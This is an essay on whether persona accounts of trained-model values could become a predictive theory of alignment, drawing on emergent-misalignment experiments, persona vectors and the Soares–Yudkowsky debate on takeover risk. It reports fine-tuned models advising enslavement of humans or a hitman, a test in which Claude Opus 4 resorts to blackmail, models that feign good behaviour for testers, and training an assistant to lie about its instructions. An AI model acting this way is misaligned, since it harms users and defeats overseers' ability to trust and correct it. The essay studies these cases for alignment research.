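# What would make an account of trained-model values a predictive theory of alignment

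## How training gives a model a character, and what persona accounts claim

A persona account explains an AI assistant's values and behaviour by the character it plays. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. According to persona accounts, such a model learns to imitate many sorts of people and characters, and later training settles which of them it plays when a user starts a conversation. The idea matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, because it offers a way to reason about what a model will do in situations its training never covered.

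In February 2026, three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, named the idea and stated it formally in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). The paper starts from the ordinary steps developers take to build an assistant.

### From predicting text to playing the Assistant

Training begins with pre-training. Developers adjust a neural network on a huge body of books, web pages, code and forum posts until it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of a word) well from the tokens before it. The result is a base model, formally a conditional probability distribution, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$, over the next token given the text so far. To generate text, a program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and repeats.

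This objective doesn't refer to people or characters, but we can still expect a base model to learn about them, because people wrote the text and what a person writes next depends on what that person believes and wants. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this with a toy encyclopedia written by three types of author. One type believed a set of propositions A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed both sets, including the contradictions between them. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without labels showing who wrote each one. Halfway through an article, a simple linear readout of the network's internal state identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, the network wrote A-type propositions 89% of the time. So the network had learned to represent coherent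 authors even though the encyclopedia as a whole was incoherent. Andreas concedes that real models infer authors less cleanly.

A base model can already serve as a crude assistant. The developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", puts the request in the user's turn, and lets the model write the Assistant's turn. One early version placed fourteen sample conversations before the request, all showing a helpful Assistant. The model is still only continuing a document in which a helpful character speaks next.

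Post-training is the training that turns a base model into a finished assistant. Developers run the model on many dialogues, reinforce replies that are helpful and accurate, and discourage harmful or mistaken ones. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), post-training usually combines training on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification of how the model should behave. Fine-tuning is a more general term for further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Post-training includes fine-tuning, but researchers can also fine-tune a finished assistant to see what changes, and much of the evidence about personas comes from such experiments.

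A persona is a character that a model can enact, with traits that show across many tasks. Post-training makes one persona, called the Assistant, the model's default in conversation. The Assistant is distinct from the network that generates its text, as Hamlet is distinct from Shakespeare.

### The persona selection model

According to the persona selection model (PSM), a language model learns during pre-training to simulate many personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text. Post-training then elicits and refines one of these, the Assistant. On this account, users of the finished product mainly interact with that character. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, adds that the refinement stays roughly within the space of personas the model already had.

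In the more formal version, Marks and colleagues treat the base model as holding a probability distribution over what the Assistant might be like. It might be helpful, or rude, or manipulative. Every training example then counts as evidence. Suppose an example shows the Assistant answering prompt *x* with answer *y*. Hypotheses under which the Assistant would probably have given that answer gain weight, and hypotheses under which it probably would not have lose weight. Writing *h* for a hypothesis about the Assistant's character, this is Bayes' rule:

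$$P(h \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, h)\,P(h)$$

Training produces a distribution of Assistant characters, so the same model can show somewhat different ones in different conversations. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, had earlier illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot never settled on an object at the start, so if the user regenerates that last reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think of the chatbot's character in the same way, as a range of characters that narrows as the conversation goes on.

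PSM therefore predicts that training on a prompt *x* and answer *y* will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say *y* in response to *x*. The prompt matters as much as the answer, since the same words can come from very different people depending on what they were asked.

Marks and colleagues credit the underlying idea to others, including Andreas, Shanahan and colleagues, and two pseudonymous writers: janus, who described language models as simulators in 2022, and nostalgebraist, who wrote *the void* (2025). OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), published eight months before PSM, contains a nearly identical rule. It suggests asking what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person might behave elsewhere.

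*A Case for Model Persona Research* defines personas more loosely, as collections of correlated propensities that need not resemble any human being. It comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies malicious personas in particular. This definition covers more cases, but it probably makes intuitions about what sort of person would do something less useful, because they only help when the propensities together resemble a person.

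### Insecure code, worked through the rule

Persona accounts are most often meant to explain one strange result. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. The requests never mentioned security. Every answer was only code, and it contained a security vulnerability with no comment to warn the user. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on coding tasks held back from training.

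The team then asked the model eight open questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the replies for harm, and the team filtered out incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, against 0% for the original GPT-4o. It said that AIs should enslave humans, and suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband. With the newer GPT-4.1 the rate rose to about 50%, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on data that is bad in one narrow way.

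These rates apply to a particular set of questions in a particular format. Misaligned answers became more common when the team had the fine-tuned GPT-4o answer in Python or JSON, which made its replies look more like the training data.

In this case, the prompt *x* is an ordinary request for code, and the answer *y* is code with a security flaw that the user did not ask for and is not told about. Marks and colleagues suggest that someone who answers this way might be malicious and want to cause harm, subversive and sabotage users, or generally sarcastic. A competent and ethical assistant would be unlikely to answer this way. Under the rule, training should therefore shift the Assistant towards malice, sabotage or sarcasm, and a malicious character will also give malicious advice on other subjects, such as a user's husband.

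Suppose, for illustration, that a model initially assigns a 1% probability to the Assistant being malicious and 99% to it being an honest helper. Suppose also that the malicious character would slip a vulnerability into half of its answers, while the helper would do so by accident in one out of a hundred. One training example with such a vulnerability then raises the probability of the malicious character from 1% to about 34%, and a second raises it to about 96%. But if the user asked for insecure code, say for a class on computer security, the helper would write it about as readily as the malicious character, so that probability would stay near 1%.

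Betley and colleagues ran this comparison. They fine-tuned models on the same insecure code, but with the user explicitly requesting it, for example for educational purposes, and found no similar misalignment. They also found none in models fine-tuned on secure code or to stop refusing harmful requests. They hypothesize that the effect depends more on the intent a model perceives behind the assistant's answers than on the content of those answers. I think the comparison with requested code is the most informative, because the code is the same and only its implication about the character differs.

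 PSM accounts for both results neatly, though both were about a year old when PSM appeared.

The rule gives the direction of the change but not its size. Taken literally, it implies that 6,000 examples of unrequested insecure code would reduce the honest helper's share to almost nothing, yet the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 20% of the time. This doesn't refute PSM, because a merely sarcastic Assistant also writes bad code and may answer many questions harmlessly, and Marks and colleagues themselves think that strictly equating fine-tuning with Bayesian conditioning is somewhat too strong. But the rule provides no way to derive the 20% for GPT-4o or the 50% for GPT-4.1.

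Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on the same insecure code. The model answered every question with code, so the team embedded the questions in a web-programming task and again found misaligned answers at a high rate. Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't require post-training, as we would expect if pre-training supplies the malicious personas. The exact rates are less reliable, because in this setting it is hard to tell a misaligned answer from more insecure code.

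Researchers have turned the effect of the request into a technique called inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes it when the model goes into use. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied this to programming answers that cheat by passing only the test the model can see, adding a request for code that works on the provided test case and fails on all other inputs. In a separate paper with the same main title, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later replied in English, but still often in capitals.

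Marks and colleagues explain inoculation by comparing it to raising children. A child who is praised for bullying learns to bully, while one who is praised for playing a bully in the school play learns to act. Tan and colleagues, who regard the educational version of the insecure-code data as a kind of inoculation, explain the effect without characters. They propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising to the model, so training puts less pressure on the model to change generally. The two explanations agree for insecure code. In the Spanish case, the character explanation seems to add little, because speaking Spanish implies almost nothing about a speaker's values. Inoculation is therefore consistent with PSM, but it is also consistent with Tan and colleagues' explanation.

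### Persona vectors

If personas are more than a manner of speaking, they should leave traces inside the network. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which researchers treat as a point in a space of many dimensions. A persona vector is a direction in that space that corresponds to a trait. Chen and colleagues used such vectors in 2025 for traits including evil and sycophancy, and Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, apply a closely related method to altruism in a small open model, Qwen 2.5-7B. It goes like this:

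1. Write a short description of altruistic answers, and have another model generate 50 moral dilemmas.
2. Put each dilemma to the model with five prefixes that encourage altruism and five that discourage it.
3. Record the activations at every layer, averaged over all the tokens of each answer.
4. Have a judge model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for altruism, and keep only the pairs in which the altruistic answer scores at least 50 and its counterpart scores below 50.
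5. Subtract the activations of the non-altruistic answer from those of the altruistic one, and average over the pairs.

For layer $\ell$ and the set $S$ of remaining pairs, with $P_i$ and $N_i$ as the activations for the altruistic and non-altruistic answers, the vector is

$$x^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \left(P_i^{(\ell)} - N_i^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Projecting the activations of a new answer onto this vector measures how strongly the trait is present. Adding a multiple of the vector while the model writes, which researchers call steering, changes the model's behaviour. In a game where the model decides how much of 100 dollars to give to another player, it gave 15 dollars on average without steering, and up to 55 when Sun and Zhang added three times the vector. Steering away from altruism had weaker and more erratic effects. In several games, their vector for forgiveness made the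 model sound more forgiving while its choices became less so, which is a reason for caution about inferring a model's values from a vector.

Lu and colleagues applied a similar method to 275 characters in three open models. The main direction of variation ran from fantastical figures such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the default Assistant was near the consultant end. In Gemma 2 27B, the only one of the three with a public base version, the main directions were nearly identical before and after post-training. This supports PSM's claim that the Assistant draws on personas from pre-training, although the base model was processing answers that the post-trained model had written. The directions captured only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat data. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the replies.

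OpenAI researchers found the closest link between these internal directions and emergent misalignment. They broke GPT-4o's activations into many features and found one that became more active after fine-tuning on incorrect answers. In pre-training text, the same feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made the original model misaligned. Steering away from it almost completely suppressed misalignment in a model fine-tuned on insecure code, but not in one fine-tuned on bad legal information.

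Marks and colleagues call PSM a useful mental model, but they are unsure how complete it is and hope for empirical theories that predict the alignment of current and future systems. Betley and colleagues, whose result surprised researchers in the field, want a science that can predict when and why an intervention will cause misalignment. What would a persona account have to do to count as a predictive theory of alignment in that sense?

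## Why some researchers demand a theory, and the four things they ask of it

The strictest answer comes from researchers who think that trial and error cannot align very capable AI, and that developers will need a scientific theory of how such minds work. The best-known members of this theory-first camp are Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California. They expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like present methods. Some mathematicians and machine-learning researchers also want a theory, for reasons to do with how neural networks learn. These writers mostly discuss AI in general and hardly mention personas, so turning their arguments into a test for persona accounts takes some work.

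### Soares's three obstacles

AI researchers once tried to develop a theory of cognition. Soares (2023) writes in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that they failed, and that the field turned to training enormous networks on enormous amounts of data, which works even if nobody understands the result. He thinks aligning smarter-than-human AI is unlikely to succeed without a science of artificial minds. He also thinks a mind that grows through training comes to care about odd things that correlate with the training signal. For example, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans ended up liking ice cream, and only when it is frozen.

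His first obstacle is the order in which discoveries would come. Anyone who understands a network well enough to direct it toward a chosen goal will also see where it is inefficient or undermines its own performance, and fixing those faults makes it more capable. Soares guesses that the big gains in capability would come before the big gains in alignment, so a science of AI could increase the danger before reducing it.

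The second is that people can't easily tell real solutions from fake ones. Soares imagines that the world has halted AI progress and must decide who may proceed. Regulators would have a hard but perhaps manageable job if several teams had already demonstrated real understanding. The teams might have hand-written small programs that do part of what a trained network does and that nobody previously knew how to write, or identified strange exploits and edge cases before running into them by trial and error. Each team would also have its own model of how AI minds will work at larger scale, and regulators could grant licences based on those models.

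Soares expects AI companies to make a messy mix of safety claims. One company will report that its AI rarely says bad words, another that its AI can't yet deceive people in tests, and a third that its AI acts submissively. Officials will have no way to rank these claims, because no theory connects any of them to what a more capable AI would do. He also gives little weight to GPT-4's skill with moral questions, which mostly shows that it can predict what people want to hear.

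The third obstacle, on which most of the case for theory rests, is that even a good theory must eventually work on the first try, in conditions where nobody has tested it.

For Soares, making AI a science again is a backup plan. He would prefer humanity to stop and look for another route to a good future, such as uploading human minds to computers.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for theory comes down to three premises:

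1. Nobody can safely test an AI in the situation that matters most, where it could kill or disempower humanity if it tried.
2. Evidence from the laboratory therefore bears on that situation only by way of a theory of how AI minds change between the two.
3. Only a theory with a record of predicting results in advance deserves that much trust.

Soares and Yudkowsky defend the first premise in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplements. The supplement *A Closer Look at Before and After* compares the problem to choosing a dictator. Suppose a country considers Bob for the job and first makes him mock dictator of his town. The townspeople can still beat him up or turn him down, so they learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do with an army. Developers could try to trick a weaker AI into believing it has a chance to seize power, but they would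 learn only about an AI gullible enough to fall for it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". He is more hopeful than Soares and Yudkowsky about solving it, but he points out that it recurs, because developers will build a more powerful AI after the first one that could take over but doesn't.

The main objection is that there may be no sharp line between safe and dangerous AI. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) give the example of Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, where AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and people can observe and correct problems. The three run Mechanize, whose critics accuse it of helping to destroy the world, so they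 have a stake in the answer.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that change may be gradual, but argues that people would still have to generalise from failures they can observe and learn from to failures that kill them. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, adds that the means of correction can itself break. In 1982, NASA sent new battery software to its Viking 1 lander on Mars. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so no later update could reach the lander.

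The reply seems right, but gradual progress still helps because it supplies more evidence and makes the last step smaller. That step might also be avoidable. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) suggests trying to keep the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI could ever take over. He thinks it would be harder to stop a group of AIs from becoming able to take over together, since defending against a superintelligent hacker might require superintelligent AI.

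The second premise bears most directly on persona accounts. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's mind may change a great deal as it becomes superintelligent, and that any successor it builds may work differently inside. Researchers who apply what they learned from the earlier mind are relying on some theory, stated or not, of how minds change.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, reach a similar premise from ordinary machine learning. Two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers in different ways, and they may behave differently on new inputs. A developer therefore can't tell from good test scores which kind of network they have. Most alignment methods change the data a model learns from. The data shape the model's internal structure, and that structure determines how the model generalises. Pepin Lehalleur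 and colleagues want a mathematical account of both links.

They offer a piece of one, from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory. Take two solutions to the same training problem. Solution $u$ is simple but misaligned, while $v$ is aligned and fits the data better, but is more complex. Let $\ell$ be a solution's average error per training example and $\lambda$ its complexity, which the theory defines precisely as the local learning coefficient. After $n$ examples, the Bayesian log-odds of the misaligned solution are approximately

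$$\log \frac{p_n(u)}{p_n(v)} \approx n\,[\ell(v) - \ell(u)] + [\lambda(v) - \lambda(u)] \log n$$

The first term is negative, because $v$ makes smaller errors, and it grows in proportion to $n$. The second is positive, because $v$ is more complex, but it grows only with the logarithm of $n$. The aligned solution therefore wins in the end, but the misaligned one has the better odds for as long as

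$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{\lambda(v) - \lambda(u)}{\ell(u) - \ell(v)}$$

Suppose the two solutions differ by 10 in complexity and by 0.01 in error per example. The right-hand side is then 1,000, and the misaligned solution remains favoured until there are about 9,100 examples. Even data that single out the aligned behaviour perfectly could therefore produce a misaligned model if there were too few examples.

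Unlike PSM's version of Bayes' rule, this formula gives a number if someone can measure the two differences. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues don't measure them for any real assistant, and they present the result as a proof of concept. The formula also describes ideal Bayesian inference, while developers train networks by adjusting their parameters step by step. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one experiment in which small networks behaved much as the formula suggests, approaching a simpler solution first and a more complex one later. The simpler solution generalised and the more complex one only memorised, so a preference for simplicity can help as well as hurt.

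Critics of the second premise reply that developers have done well without such a theory. Barnett and colleagues note that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and patched it. Sam Marks, the first author of the PSM paper, makes a more careful version of this argument in the discussion under Yudkowsky's post. He agrees that there will be critical tries, but he expects work with weaker AIs to reduce the risk of catastrophe substantially, by an amount that depends partly on how similar they are to the stronger ones.

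The disagreement is about whether people can learn enough from weaker AIs. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that they can learn something, and he says he has never asked anyone to get everything right from pure theory. If ten things change between the laboratory and the dangerous case, and a safety method has an independent 90% chance of surviving each change, it survives all ten only 35% of the time. If the chance is 99% per change, that rises to 90%. As several commenters pointed out, nothing in Yudkowsky's post settles which figure is closer to the truth. Historical analogies can't settle it either. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues recall that tinkerers built the first steam engines, and that engineers needed thermodynamics only once higher pressures and temperatures began to cause fatal accidents. That shows theory can become necessary, but people also learned a lot from the accidents, and the first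 premise rules out learning that way.

Carlsmith raises a different difficulty, which is that people predict one another mostly from behaviour, with very little understanding of brains. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one. Researchers are in a much better position with AIs than with people, because they can test one system in an enormous number of safe situations, find which details produce a worrying behaviour, and watch how the pattern changes during training. Carlsmith imagines a button that displays a summary of an AI's behaviour in every situation developers can safely test.

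This approach has an obvious weakness, as Carlsmith acknowledges, because an AI might behave well during tests in order to mislead the testers. But he still expects the data to support detailed theories of AI psychology, with categories comparable to "integrity" or "narcissism" in people. So his proposal conflicts only with the stricter view that the theory must describe a network's internal workings. A persona account is roughly the kind of theory Carlsmith has in mind, and the second premise doesn't exclude it.

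Yudkowsky and Soares would probably still object to the content of a persona account. In another supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they argue that whatever makes an AI seem friendly in situations like its training will probably not keep it friendly once it matures and creates new options for itself. A persona account would need to explain why a friendly character would last through that change, or when it wouldn't.

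The supplement *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* uses the Titan submersible as its example for the third premise. The Titan's operator, OceanGate, fitted the carbon-fibre hull with acoustic sensors and strain gauges, and answered critics by saying it was monitoring the hull. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang on the way up, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in strain. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. The Titan made several more deep dives before it imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard. OceanGate had plenty of measurements but no theory of carbon-fibre hulls that it could use to identify the dangerous readings.

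Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are in the same position. In controlled experiments, researchers can sometimes induce current AIs to try to kill their operators. The supplement concedes that nobody knows how much such an AI is playing the part it thinks an AI should play and how much it is thinking strategically. A persona account ought to be able to help answer this question, and an answer would be very useful even to people who otherwise have no use for personas.

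Methods that work don't count as a theory on this view. The book's eleventh chapter, *An Alchemy, Not a Science*, takes its title from the comparison that Yudkowsky develops in his 2026 post. Medieval alchemists had many observations and recipes that worked, but they couldn't predict what they would observe or which new recipes would succeed. He allows that a lab researcher who makes no claims about future models is more like a nineteenth-century metallurgist, who also worked from recipes but, unlike the alchemists, didn't promise immortality.

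The third premise requires a theory to have a record of success, but its own supporters show that a good record can mislead. Soares's example is Newtonian mechanics, a superb theory that fails at speeds nobody had tested. The premise therefore has to mean that a good record is necessary but not sufficient. Soares also recommends choosing the least ambitious task that would do the job, so that the theory has to extrapolate less far.

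Space missions suggest that this is reasonable. NASA understood the relevant physics almost perfectly when it launched the Mars Observer in 1992, but it lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because leaked fuel vapour exploded. Yudkowsky takes this as a warning, but adds that NASA came close in a way no alchemist could have. Carlsmith cites the moon landing, which succeeded on the first attempt because engineers had learned enough when the stakes were lower. A good record evidently makes success in new conditions somewhat more likely, and how much depends on how new they are.

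The theory may also be impossible to develop. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that interpretability research has already found meaningful structure inside large models, and that astronomers once thought the interior of stars could not be studied. They admit, though, that we may never understand models as well as safety requires. In that case, the three premises still hold and become an argument against building such AI, a conclusion Soares already draws.

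### Four demands

The researchers who demand a theory have no agreed list of requirements for it. The four demands below are a synthesis of several texts, none of which contains them all in this form.

1. A theory makes advance quantitative predictions if its users can derive from it a number or range for a measurable result, and fix it before anyone knows the result.
2. A theory guides interventions if its users can work out from it, before trying them, which changes to a model's training or internals will produce a chosen change in behaviour and which will not.
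3. A theory has a stated domain of validity if its holders specify, in terms that other people can check, the conditions in which its predictions should hold and those in which they should fail.
4. A theory extrapolates to untested capability if predictions that its users derive only from weaker models turn out to be right for models more capable than any they had tested.

The first demand comes mainly from Soares, who wants understanding that "lets one predict weird cognitive bugs in advance". His examples are not quantitative, since a bug either turns up or doesn't. The demand for numbers comes from Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, who want a mathematical science of alignment, and to some extent from Yudkowsky and Soares, who describe a mature field as one with theories about exactly what changes as an AI gets a little smarter. Numbers make it harder to be right by being vague. A prediction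 that training on insecure code will cause "some misalignment" is correct whether the rate is 1% or 50%.

Guidance for interventions is closest to what Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call patterning, or knowing what patterns a developer is putting into the training data and how they will affect the model's behaviour. They describe interpretability as learning to read a model and patterning as learning to write one. The Titan story supports the same demand, because a warning is of little use to people who don't know what to do about it. Yudkowsky's remark about recipes also supports it, because a chemist, unlike an alchemist repeating a successful procedure, can predict which untried one will work.

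The third demand has the least support. Soares's Newtonian example implies it, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues follow it in practice when they note that most results in singular learning theory concern Bayesian inference, but none of them states it as a requirement. It is on the list because without it nobody can tell whether a failed prediction refutes a theory or falls outside its scope.

The fourth demand, extrapolation, is the purpose of the whole argument. Soares hopes for rival models of how AI minds will work at larger scale, and he and Yudkowsky say that any use of laboratory evidence depends on a theory of how minds change. A persona account could meet the first three demands on every model in use today and still fail this one. It would then be a useful science of current assistants, but Soares and Yudkowsky would not rely on it for a superintelligence.

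The demands also differ in how soon researchers can check them. They can test predictions and interventions on existing models within weeks. They can test extrapolation only in part, by making a prediction from one generation of models and waiting to check it on the next. They can't test the final extrapolation, to an AI that could take over, until such an AI exists.

### Does the camp meet its own standard?

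Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of failing to do what they ask of others. The critics agree that demanding evidence of a hostile superintelligence would be unreasonable, so they ask only for a theory that makes some testable prediction about earlier systems, and they find none. They say Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models or predict that AI with today's abilities would be so easy to make friendly, and have since described each new result as compatible with what they always believed.

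In the supplements to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of evidence for "alien drives" in current AI, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail in a test, xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler, and ChatGPT becoming extremely sycophantic after an update. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are recognisably human vices. Persona accounts fit that reading well, since pre-training text contains many examples of blackmail, Nazism and flattery. Yudkowsky and Soares also assembled the list after the events, so it is accommodation, meaning they fitted an explanation to results they already knew.

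In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply, S.K. argues that the absence of AI plots so far proves little, because no existing model could survive on its own or take over, so a model would gain nothing by trying. S.K. also points to GPT-4o's fixation on spirals, which is harder to explain as a human vice. The argument about plots is sound, but if we should expect peaceful behaviour from today's models whether or not the theory is true, then today's models can't provide much support for the theory either.

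In an exchange on the forum LessWrong, one participant expected AI to look great until it explodes. A critic answered that a theory is weaker if it allows anything to happen before the explosion, because evidence favours whichever theory gave the higher probability to what actually happened. For example, suppose one theory gives a 90% probability to each of five independent results and another gives 50%. If all five occur, the odds shift towards the first theory by a factor of about 19.

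The first participant replied that the two sides probably made the same short-term predictions, so neither would gain anything from them. The critic disagreed, noting that writers on AI risk had long claimed that specifying human goals is laborious and fragile. Anyone who believed this, the critic argued, should have expected great difficulty in getting GPT-4 to help people in the way they intended, but it proved much easier than that. Another participant defended the older worries by comparing them to a theory of Go, which shouldn't lose credit because it doesn't help with a chess move.

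The comparison with Go explains why today's models can't refute the theory. But a theory that makes no claims about today's models can't build a track record on them, and under the third premise, a theory needs a track record before we trust it about superintelligence. The charge of double standards is therefore right about one part of what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. In their book, they call it "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature AI's preferences will match ours, however developers train it. That is a confident prediction about AI at an untested level of capability, and it rests on the sort of theory they tell others not to rely on.

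The case for theory survives because none of its premises depends on that prediction. An inspector can refuse to certify a bridge without a theory of when it will fall. The relevant comparison for persona accounts is with the LessWrong critic, whose views about AI risk came with claims about present models. A persona account also includes such claims, so it can build a good track record if they hold up and lose it if they fail.

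## What counts as predicting a result in advance

An advance prediction is made before anyone knows the result, and an explanation made afterward is called an accommodation. PSM's explanation of emergent misalignment is an accommodation because Marks and colleagues already knew how the experiment had turned out.

A theory can gain support from explaining a result that was already known. Astronomers had known about the odd drift in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein explained it, and the explanation still counted in favour of general relativity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), some philosophers therefore care less about when a fact became known than about whether the theorist built the theory to fit it. According to these philosophers, Einstein hadn't used Mercury's orbit to build his theory.

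### Why the order might matter

One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, writes down the results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down the same list of 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Most people would trust the second person far more about the last toss, and *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) defends this reaction. The first person has shown only that they can record what they saw, but the second almost certainly has a reliable method, because the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in $2^{99}$.

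Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, applied a similar standard to whole research programmes. He described a programme as having a hard core of claims that its supporters never give up, and a belt of secondary hypotheses that they adjust when evidence doesn't fit. The programme is progressive if each new version predicts an unexpected fact and at least some of these predictions are confirmed. Lakatos regards it as pseudoscience if its supporters adjust the belt only after surprises.

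Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), argue that a theory built to fit known data risks overfitting. Data contain noise, so a theory that fits them perfectly has usually fitted some of the noise as well, and it will do worse on new data. In their example, an imaginary scientist called Penny Predictor sees part of the data, proposes a theory and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator sees all of the data before proposing hers. Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit, but we can't tell from the fit alone whether Annie did.

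There is a standard way to penalise overfitting, the Akaike information criterion. It takes the logarithm of the probability that a model's best-fitting version gives to the data, and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters, $k$:

$$\text{score} = \log P(\text{data} \mid \text{best fit}) - k$$

Suppose a straight line with two parameters has a log-probability of −12, and a wavy curve with eight has −8. The curve fits better, but subtracting one for each parameter gives the line −14 and the curve −16, so we should expect the line to predict new points more accurately.

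### The case that only the fit counts

John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions mostly impressed the ignorant, and John Maynard Keynes called their special virtue "altogether imaginary". Keynes judged a theory by how well it fits the evidence and what other reasons there are to believe it, so a lucky guess is no better supported for being made before the data came in. Predictions look special because people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have other reasons to believe it.

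Colin Howson, who shares this view, gives the example of an urn with an unknown share of black tickets. If we draw 1,000 tickets, putting each one back, and 300 are black, we can propose that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. We built this hypothesis from the data, and the data support it very well.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hitchcock and Sober accept that if we can compute both theories' scores, it doesn't matter who saw the data first. The urn is such a case because only one number is unknown. Timing becomes useful evidence when we can't see how much freedom the theorist had. A few philosophers think timing matters even to someone who knows all the relevant facts, but that dispute makes little difference here.

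Most of PSM is in words, so nobody can count its adjustable parts. That is why its history of prediction matters. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, the philosopher John Worrall offers another test, which is whether the theorist needed the result to settle something the theory left open. The order of theory and evidence doesn't matter in itself, on his view. For example, if a physicist uses the light and dark bands produced by a sodium lamp to calculate the wavelength of sodium light, the bands then give little support to the idea that light is a wave, because the calculation assumed it.

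PSM doesn't specify which character a piece of training data suggests. Most insecure code probably comes from careless or inexperienced programmers, so someone reasoning from the persona idea in 2024 could easily have expected fine-tuning on it to produce a careless or inexperienced assistant. That assistant would make mistakes on many subjects, but it wouldn't recommend a hitman. Only the experiment showed that a malicious character was the better guess, so by Worrall's test the main result gives the core idea little support.

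The comparison with requested code is a stronger case for PSM. If unrequested flaws suggest malice, then without further adjustment the effect should mostly disappear when the user asks for the flaws. Both results appeared in the same paper, so someone who judges by dates gives PSM no credit for either, while Worrall could give it some credit for the second. Tan and colleagues' explanation, that the request makes the trait less surprising, would earn the same credit.

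### A ladder of predictions

Predictions also differ in how easily they could have failed. Karl Popper thought a confirmation should count only if the prediction was risky, meaning that without the theory we would have expected something else. In 1967 the psychologist Paul Meehl made a related complaint, that researchers in his field mostly predicted that one group would score higher than another. Almost any two groups differ a little, so a large enough study will find some difference, and a worthless theory has about an even chance of getting its direction right. Physicists predict numbers, so better measurements make their theories easier to refute.

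The same holds for fine-tuning. A random guess gets the direction of a change right half the time, and the full order of five cases right once in 120 tries. If every misalignment rate from 0% to 100% were equally likely, a guess would come within two percentage points about once in 25 tries, and getting several such rates right by luck would be very unlikely. The ladder below runs roughly from the weakest kind of prediction to the strongest.

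1. Direction of change. Suppose developers want an assistant to keep its instructions confidential. They could train it to say that it doesn't know what they are, or that it can't reveal them. Marks and colleagues predict that the first answer, which is a lie, will make the Assistant more willing to lie in general. They don't say by how much.

2. Ranking of cases. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, ranked 822 prompts by how close each one was to the fine-tuning data in the model's activations before fine-tuning. The closer prompts drew more harmful answers afterwards. The average rank correlation was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect ordering by distance and 0 no relation. They grouped the prompts into bins of up to 20 first, which smooths out noise, and reported the layer with the best correlation, though many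 other layers also showed the effect.

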